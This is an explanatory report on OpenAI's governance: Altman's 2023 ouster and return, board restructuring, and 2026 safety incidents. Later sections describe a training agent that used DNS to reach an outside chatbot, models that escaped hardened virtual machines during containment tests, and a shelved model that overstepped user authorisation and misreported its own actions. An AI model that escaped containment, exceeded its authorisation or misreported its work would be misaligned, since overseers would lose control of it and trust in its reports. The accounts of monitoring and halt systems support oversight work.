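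Two years later, Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. But he did not withdraw the accusations, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had little to gain from calling its chief executive a liar, which makes that part of his testimony more credible. The same interest is a reason for some caution about his criticism of the directors, which suited OpenAI's defence.

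Murati supplied most of the board's written evidence, including much of what the memo relied on, so her testimony matters more than his, and it largely supports what he wrote. In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She accused him of "creating chaos", pitting executives against one another and undermining her in her job, and said that he was at times deceptive. But she also said that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times.

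Toner and McCauley gave first-hand accounts of supervising Altman. Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Ringer (2026) reported that she also accused him of regularly "putting words in other people's mouths" to steer colleagues. McCauley described repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." But when she said that others at the company were copying his dishonesty, she was passing on what staff had told the board.

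### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers led a special committee of the new board, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the dismissal. By March 2024 the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. OpenAI then published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

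WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers and business partners. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without first warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

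That last finding does not clear Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons, meaning that the directors did believe Altman had not been candid. The summary contains no finding about whether they were right, in general or about ChatGPT, the startup fund or any other case.

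OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Critics complained that outsiders had only the company's own summary of an investigation into its chief executive. According to *The New Yorker*, many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman told the magazine that the lawyers had briefed the new directors orally, but someone involved in the process disputed this.

The directors who received the findings had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they would have found it awkward to conclude that he should go. They may still have weighed the evidence. Taylor publicly acknowledged that their predecessors had acted in good faith, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, although he was too far removed from the investigation to assess it. A full report might have settled some open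 questions, such as whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review, which company records should show.

### Safety, honesty, management or inexperience

Some early press reports linked the dismissal to a technical breakthrough that had alarmed staff. Toner disputed this in 2024, and WilmerHale's findings contradict it. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", though one of her examples was about a safety review.

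Safety still had something to do with the dismissal. Directors who can't trust what they are told about safety reviews can't tell whether a product is safe, so Toner's complaint about inaccurate information concerns both honesty and safety. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The nonprofit's mission gave the directors a reason not to tolerate Altman's alleged lack of candour, which the board of an ordinary, fast-growing company might have accepted. But the record doesn't show that they dismissed him to stop a dangerous model.

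Conflict among executives explains much of the evidence and some of the timing. Sutskever and Murati were both complaining about their boss, and Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Some of what they described could have been poor management rather than deliberate deception. As an example of lying in the Pachocki episode, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things. An executive who dislikes confrontation might do the same without intending to deceive, although colleagues would find him just as hard to rely on.

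The board's inexperience explains how it acted better than why it acted. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". WilmerHale's criticism of the board for not holding an inquiry also supports this explanation. A more experienced board might have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon, presented the accusations to Altman and recorded his answers, and still have dismissed him.

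The record best supports the directors' own explanation, which is that they had stopped believing what Altman told them. Toner and McCauley said so under oath, and WilmerHale found the same loss of trust, even though it was working for a board that had good reason to want stability. It is less certain whether Altman deserved to lose their trust. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all accused him of deception, but their accounts were not independent, because Sutskever relied on Murati, and Toner and McCauley relied partly on Sutskever. There is good evidence that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT, and OpenAI accepted that the startup fund was in his name. The accusations that he deliberately lied depend mainly on the accounts of people who had fallen out with him, and he denies lying.

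The directors did not need proof of a deliberate lie to conclude that they could no longer work with Altman, but convincing employees and investors was harder. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and publishing the screenshots could have exposed Murati as their source on the day the directors made her interim chief executive.

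## Why was Sam Altman back within five days?

When OpenAI (2023) announced Sam Altman's dismissal on Friday, 17 November 2023, it said the board anticipated "a seamless transition" to Mira Murati as interim chief executive. By the following Wednesday, the directors had replaced Murati too, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back. The directors still had the legal power they had used to dismiss him, but they gave way because employees, investors and Microsoft could take away most of what made OpenAI worth controlling.

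### The five days

Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday, 16 November, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around noon on Friday, California time, minutes before it took effect. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman but said he would keep his job at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, left with him. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had received little notice.

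By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then missed the deadline. Altman seems to have believed this, because he later asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. By then Murati was working against the directors who had appointed her. Bloomberg reported that she and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, wanted a new board, and her text messages show that she had used her position to rehire Altman. The directors looked for somebody else to run the company and, after at least two candidates reportedly turned them down, chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. In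 a statement that day, they stood by the dismissal and said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." He offered to walk away if that would help. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and OpenAI's employees began signing a letter calling on the whole board to resign. Sutskever signed it too. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still refusing to resign.

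The two sides kept negotiating on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday, 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo (Fortune, 2023). Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms to staff a week later. Murati returned as chief technology officer, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, and an independent committee would oversee a review of the events, which became the WilmerHale investigation.

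The terms were a compromise that favored Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, even though Altman had insisted several times, according to *The New Yorker*, that every director who voted against him should go. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at this point.

### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

Sutskever said in his deposition that, during the weekend, Toner told OpenAI's other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. By his account, the directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

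Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for a merger. He confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that the talks took place, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Toner disputes Sutskever's account. Marketing AI Institute understood him to have named her as the person who suggested the merger, and reported that she quickly denied it on social media. According to press reports from 2023, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate, which would suggest that the approach came from OpenAI's side, but not which director made it. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a conflict of interest by asking Sutskever about Toner's past association with the funder Open Philanthropy, and about the funder's links to Daniela Amodei's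 husband, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's association, and nothing in his answers shows that it influenced her.

A merger would have given the directors a complete leadership team with experience training frontier models, to replace the one they were about to lose. But OpenAI's researchers could still have followed Altman.

### Why legal authority was not enough

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that power in a company can come from access to a critical resource as well as from ownership. A critical resource is something scarce and valuable to the business, such as an idea, a skill or a machine. When a company gives an employee access to one, the employee gains power by learning to use it well.

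Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* illustrates the theory with a brokerage that gives a new broker the names of possible clients. At first, the brokerage can easily give those names to someone else. Once the broker has built close relationships with the clients, they may leave when the broker does, so the brokerage has helped to create the broker's power over it.

Chicago Booth also describes how this went wrong for the owners of Saatchi & Saatchi, then a very large advertising agency. In 1994, American fund managers who controlled 30% of its shares opposed a generous pay package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several important executives followed, and their new agency soon won many of the old one's clients. The fund managers had successfully used their legal rights but lost much of what they thought they owned. Rajan and Zingales' *The Influence of the Financial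 Revolution on the Nature of Firms* explains that colleagues and clients followed Saatchi because they had grown used to working with him and would have been less productive without him.

OpenAI's directors were in a similar position. They had legal authority over the company and controlled its name, contracts and existing models, but not its employees' knowledge of how to build the next one. They had also let Altman manage the relationships with Microsoft and other investors, as the brokerage let its broker manage the clients, and had few relationships of their own with the people OpenAI depended on.

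Rajan and Zingales observed that managers can break away more easily when outside investors will pay for new equipment. A frontier AI company's data centres normally protect it from such a departure, because a group of researchers can't quickly replace them. But Microsoft could give OpenAI's researchers the computing power they needed.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $10 billion, partly in computing credits, and OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. The directors could not have replaced Microsoft in a few days. Microsoft could offer the same computing power to the people who were leaving, so it did not need to threaten to cut OpenAI off.

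Nadella gave his reasons at the trial in May 2026. He feared that employees would leave "en masse" and wanted to help the board regain control of them, because he thought a mass departure would be very bad for both companies, according to California Insider. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That was about a third of what investors thought OpenAI was worth.

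Nadella's denial may well be true, but whatever he intended, the offer undermined the directors' best argument for refusing to give in. At a meeting that week, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Employees found this shocking and repeated the remark in their letter. But the position is defensible, because the director of a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, although he thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

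Toner's argument holds only if closing OpenAI would stop the work or make it safer. If everybody moved to Microsoft, the same people would build similar models at an ordinary company, where no nonprofit board could overrule them. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, California Insider reported.

### The share sale

Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *The Information* reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after he returned.

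Rajan and Zingales recommend giving employees shares gradually to encourage them to stay. But at OpenAI, the shares probably made employees want Altman back, because his return was the quickest way to protect the shares' value. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the tender price might have been unable to sell them if Thrive withdrew, and the shares could have become almost worthless if enough colleagues left.

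### How the letter gathered signatures

Hundreds of employees may want the same thing and still do nothing, because nobody wants to be the only one to threaten their employer. Suppose ten employees want their board to reverse a decision, and the board will do so only if at least seven of them sign a letter. Compared with staying silent, signing gains an employee 2 points if the letter works, because they stood by their colleagues and the returning chief executive. It loses them 8 points if the letter fails, because the directors then know who opposed them.

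An employee who signs loses 8 points if nobody else signs and gains 2 if everyone else does. An employee who is unsure should sign only if the chance of success is above 80%, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 2) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 8).

An employee with a job offer from another company loses less if the effort fails. If the offer reduces the loss from 8 points to 1, the employee needs only a 33% chance of success to justify signing. A visible count of signatures raises the chance of success. The table shows the average value of signing, assuming each colleague who has not yet signed has a 50% chance of doing so.

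| Signatures already on the letter | Chance that it reaches seven if you sign | Value of signing without a job offer | Value of signing with a job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | −5.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 36% | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 81% | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| 6 | 100% | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The job offer means a cautious employee signs once one colleague has signed, rather than waiting for four. In practice, people also become more likely to sign as they see others sign, which would make the number of signatures grow even faster.

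Murati's signature came first on the OpenAI employees' letter, as Field reported, so employees could see that a senior executive had taken the risk before them. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, which counted more than 500 names. The total had passed 700 by the time of South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Signing also committed employees to less than resigning would have, because they wrote only that they "may choose to" leave.

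Nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left. Altman told staff afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The directors had to decide without knowing, and even if only a third of the signatories had followed through on the threat, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people.

### Did employees believe in Altman?

The best evidence of loyalty is that Pachocki and other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before there was a letter to sign. Many others posted hearts online in support of Altman. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, was predicting the company's future as much as praising Altman when he wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

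The signatures are a poor guide to what employees thought of Altman. Sutskever had accused him of lying and Murati had supplied most of the evidence, yet both signed.

Sutskever defended the dismissal to staff on Friday, but on Monday he publicly regretted his part in the board's actions and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. He later testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and CTech reported that he avoided the internet that weekend and did not at first know about the revolt. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he told the jury in 2026 he had signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He did not say that he had regained confidence in Altman. He had a large financial interest, worth about $5 billion by November 2025, but he testified that he had not worried about losing it at the time.

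Murati's position is harder to understand. She said she had wanted Altman to stay, and she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially strengthened the board's own, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. According to Toner, Murati would not remain interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision, but they needed her support to do that. Toner complained that Murati waited to see who would win and didn't realize that her own support would decide the outcome.

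Murati's messages partly support Toner. On Sunday night she told Altman that the directors had gone through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, so she knew more about the case against him than almost anyone who signed after her. But criticising a manager is different from asking a board to dismiss him, and she may have thought his removal would do more harm than his behaviour had.

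Peer pressure must have grown as more employees signed. By Monday night only 23 had not, and they could expect to work for Altman again if he returned. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. She had reason to play down his popularity, and she did not show how many felt that way. Still, it is impossible to tell from a public list who admired Altman and who was afraid to be missing from it, though a secret ballot might have separated the two groups.

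Fear that the company would collapse probably explains more signatures than any other motive, since people who disagreed about Altman could share it. That fear is hard to separate from financial interest, because a collapse would also have ended the share sale.

### Could the board have won?

The directors made their position much worse by refusing to give examples. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He called the affair "amateur city". Employees knew even less. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, but executives had told staff in a memo, reported by Axios, that malfeasance was not the reason. The directors could have explained, without revealing Murati as a source, that they had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released and had not known who owned the startup fund. These examples might have seemed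 minor to employees, but they would have shown that the dispute was about oversight.

Murati's support would have mattered more than any document. Before the vote, the directors could have asked her whether she would defend the decision to the staff. If she had agreed, many employees might have waited to hear more, and she would not have been the first to sign a letter against the board. If she had refused, the directors would at least have known that they had no successor.

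The directors could also have waited for the tender offer to close, which would have removed one source of anger, or spoken to Nadella before Friday. Either step would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and Sutskever believed that Altman would then make the discussions disappear. Sutskever had reason to worry, since Altman quickly assembled advisers after his dismissal, including Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, according to *The New Yorker*. A formal inquiry, with Altman on leave until it finished, would have produced better evidence but given Altman weeks to organise.

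Rajan and Zingales would place the mistake much earlier. They argue that long before Saatchi & Saatchi's directors challenged the chairman, they should have involved themselves in details such as who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. OpenAI's directors could similarly have built their own relationships with Microsoft and senior researchers, and filled the three empty board seats. Adding directors might have made it more difficult to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and the staff would have found a larger majority harder to ignore.

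The board would have had a reasonable chance of upholding its decision and keeping most of the staff if it had secured Murati's public support, given a few specific reasons for the firing and done some preparation with Microsoft. By Monday night its chances were poor. The three remaining directors could still have refused to resign, and no employee or investor had an obvious legal way to remove them quickly. But they would then have controlled OpenAI's existing models while many of the people who knew how to improve them went to work for Altman at Microsoft.

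## Did the changes made after 2023 strengthen OpenAI's board?

The changes gave the board stronger legal powers. A committee of directors can now stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the company's agreements with two state attorneys general include that power. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business it controls, and the public record of 2026 rarely shows directors, rather than managers, making decisions.

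### A committee that can delay releases

The board that took over after Altman's return in November 2023 had three members. By autumn 2026 the nonprofit's board had eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. OpenAI had therefore filled the vacancies that left the board so small in 2023, but creating the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 probably mattered more.

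The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then recommended a stronger role for itself. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The directors set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September.

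In an ordinary release decision under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Managers therefore decide unless the committee steps in. Zico Kolter testified that the committee did step in to request two delays. By his account nobody resisted, so we don't know what would have happened if executives had refused.

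### Former employees against the restructuring

While the committee was taking on this role, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the plan on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary.

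OpenAI also needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises the state's charities. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them file an amicus brief, a submission by non-parties, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request. The former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people signed an open letter urging Jennings and Bonta to halt the restructuring. Nine were former employees, five of whom had also joined the brief, and the others included the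 computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter was probably the better tactic, because Jennings and Bonta could withhold an approval that OpenAI needed quickly.

OpenAI replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit. It added that its business would be structured similarly to companies such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group behind the letter answered that none of the former employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

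OpenAI later changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. Jennings attributed this to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Her review began six months before the letter, and a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups was also pressing Bonta, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed. They did not stop the restructuring, and they saved only some of the old safeguards. The first column of this table follows the summary of their letter in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

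| Safeguard the letter defended | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission takes precedence over profit | True for safety and security; on other matters the business's directors balance the two |
| Directors have a duty to the public that attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's directors still have this duty |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit receives the rest | The agreement with California contains no cap; the nonprofit owns shares and a warrant instead |
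| A majority of the nonprofit's directors are independent | The agreement with California requires an independent majority on the business's board |
| The nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | It does so only through its powers over safety and the choice of directors |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to building such AI | The business must publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains this promise |

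### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructured nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion towards health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). It controls the business, OpenAI Group, through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it keeps the sole right to choose OpenAI Group's directors, and OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets (California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, 2025).

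The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and he can hire experts to examine the transaction at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives him time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. Members of a Foundation committee must also be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior OpenAI managers must be available every quarter, so he may hear about a problem before he receives formal notice.

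Several conditions strengthen the Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. The chair can still attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, which is a stronger power than the *Preparedness Framework* describes.

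These rights would have addressed some of the directors' 2023 complaints about Altman. OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, which would be difficult to do again if the committee had to approve the release first. But Helen Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The committee's chair sees what OpenAI Group's directors see, so an executive who misled them about a safety review would probably mislead the chair too.

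The committee's powers before a release are also less clear. Both attorneys general mention halting releases, but neither mentions halting a training run. The approval right covers safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, which may be enough to let the committee halt one. The right's exact scope depends on the contract, which OpenAI must give to Bonta under the memorandum but does not have to publish. The committee's powers before release matter because the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

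### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The overlap between the boards partly supports his criticism. If the committee tried to stop a release and OpenAI Group's directors refused to comply, the Foundation could replace them, but that would require six votes on its 11-member board. Only two of the Foundation's directors don't also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They would have to persuade at least four of the other nine, who would be judging their own conduct.

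The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may remind directors that the mission comes first at the Foundation, but the Foundation still lacks a separate set of people to make decisions when the two boards' interests conflict.

Completely separate boards would have a different weakness, because directors with no role in the business would know less about it and could become as isolated as the outside directors were in 2023. Kolter's position is a compromise, since he can attend the business's meetings but is not responsible for its profits.

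Delaware gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became the second on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. California's memorandum called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP means the nonprofit). "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition. The paper suspects that OpenAI appointed him partly for publicity during the uproar over the summer's incidents.

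Christiano does not seem to have been chosen for his agreeableness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the safety committee as well as the board, and he can assess technical evidence that most directors would have to take on trust. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". We can apply that test, at least in part, using the events of 2026.

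### Who decided to stop in 2026?

| Decision | Who the public record shows deciding |
|---|---|
| Two delays that Kolter described in May 2026 | The committee requested them |
| Training pause announced in August | OpenAI, with no person or committee named |
| Training pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI again, after monitoring had detected a problem |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Probably management; the head of safety explained the reasons |
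| Moving a model from research to staff use, and then to the public | Safety reviews inside the company, which the committee oversees |

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model the company planned to release, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires adequate safeguards during development at that level, even for a model OpenAI does not plan to release. Managers therefore had a written reason to stop without an order from the board. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources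 towards safety, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it began rewriting its safety rules.

The September pause began after an AI agent training on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after about two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Japanese news report that gives this chronology, attributes both pauses to the company and does not identify who ordered them.

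No board could have responded in 18 minutes, so it makes sense for staff to handle the first hours of an emergency. But directors could still have had a say in when to resume. OpenAI had eleven days to decide, enough time for the committee to ask for evidence that the new barriers worked. That evidence would have needed expert scrutiny. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its improved containment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that isolates a program from the computer running it).

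GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a model failing a safety test. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain's role suggests that management made the decision, though the committee may have approved or requested it.

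The same caution applies to both pauses. The public learned of the committee's two earlier requests for delay because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit, and similar requests in the summer could have remained private. The record shows that managers sometimes accepted costly delays, but not whether they would have done so without a committee that could overrule them. Executives may hold back a weak model partly because they expect directors to reject it, and a board can have considerable influence this way without issuing an order.

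### The new review and halt procedures

On 18 November OpenAI set out its procedures in more detail. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff must complete a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at any stage, and the committee oversees them.

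The second stage matters because a model that employees can use for ordinary work can reach the internet, OpenAI's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before wider internal use. A committee that looked only at public releases would miss the decision to allow that wider use.

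OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It cuts off the model through the infrastructure that runs it, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop producing output. The system makes a halt order enforceable, whereas directors could previously only ask managers to stop. But 日本時事新聞 does not report who may give the order, and the system strengthens the board only if the committee can have it used.

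Managers also keep considerable control over what the public learns. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The committee could presumably ask to review these disputes, and it would learn more from the incidents OpenAI chose not to publish than from the published ones.

### What did the committee know that summer?

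Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026, the day Christiano joined the board. He asked when the committee had learned of the summer's security breaches, and what part it had played in the investigation and the work with outside auditors (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked for any committee recommendations that the board or company had rejected or not carried out, and wanted answers by 24 September.

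The date the committee was informed would help explain what went wrong. OpenAI's responders had seen warning signs in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the committee knew in June, its members would have to explain why they let the tests continue. If they found out only after the attack, their right to halt a model had been of little use because nobody had told them about the warning signs. The list of rejected recommendations would be just as useful, since it could show how executives respond when they disagree with the committee.

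OpenAI has since named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, who may give directors another source of information. Lehane acknowledged the wider difficulty that frontier AI companies "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

### Executive changes and Greg Brockman

OpenAI's board removed Brockman as its chairman in 2023. By August 2026 he was the company's president and had enough authority to tell its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Dresser had been in the job for eight months. Executives normally make such decisions, so her departure is better evidence about Brockman's position than about the board's.

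The Information's headline also linked Brockman's push into cybersecurity to "a Showdown Over AI Safety". As Lehane describes it, Brockman argues publicly that there is a limited "defenders window" in which advanced AI can help people protect important systems before attackers widely acquire similar capabilities. This is a reason to get capable models to defenders quickly. A more cautious colleague might answer that OpenAI should first make sure it can contain them, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face. But the headline does not establish who opposed Brockman, what they wanted him to change, or whether any director got involved.

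## How did OpenAI's safety staff and management come into conflict in 2024?

In May 2024, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned and accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. Altman and Brockman responded by defending its approach. Within weeks, other former employees said that OpenAI had broken a promise of computing power and used contracts that kept people quiet after they left. One said that OpenAI had dismissed him partly for warning the board.

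### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Developers already trained models using human ratings of their answers, but *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that this would stop working once people could no longer judge the answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code.

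The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining research. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them. Work like this needs a lot of chips, which product teams also want. A manager can stop an experiment just by refusing a request for chips.

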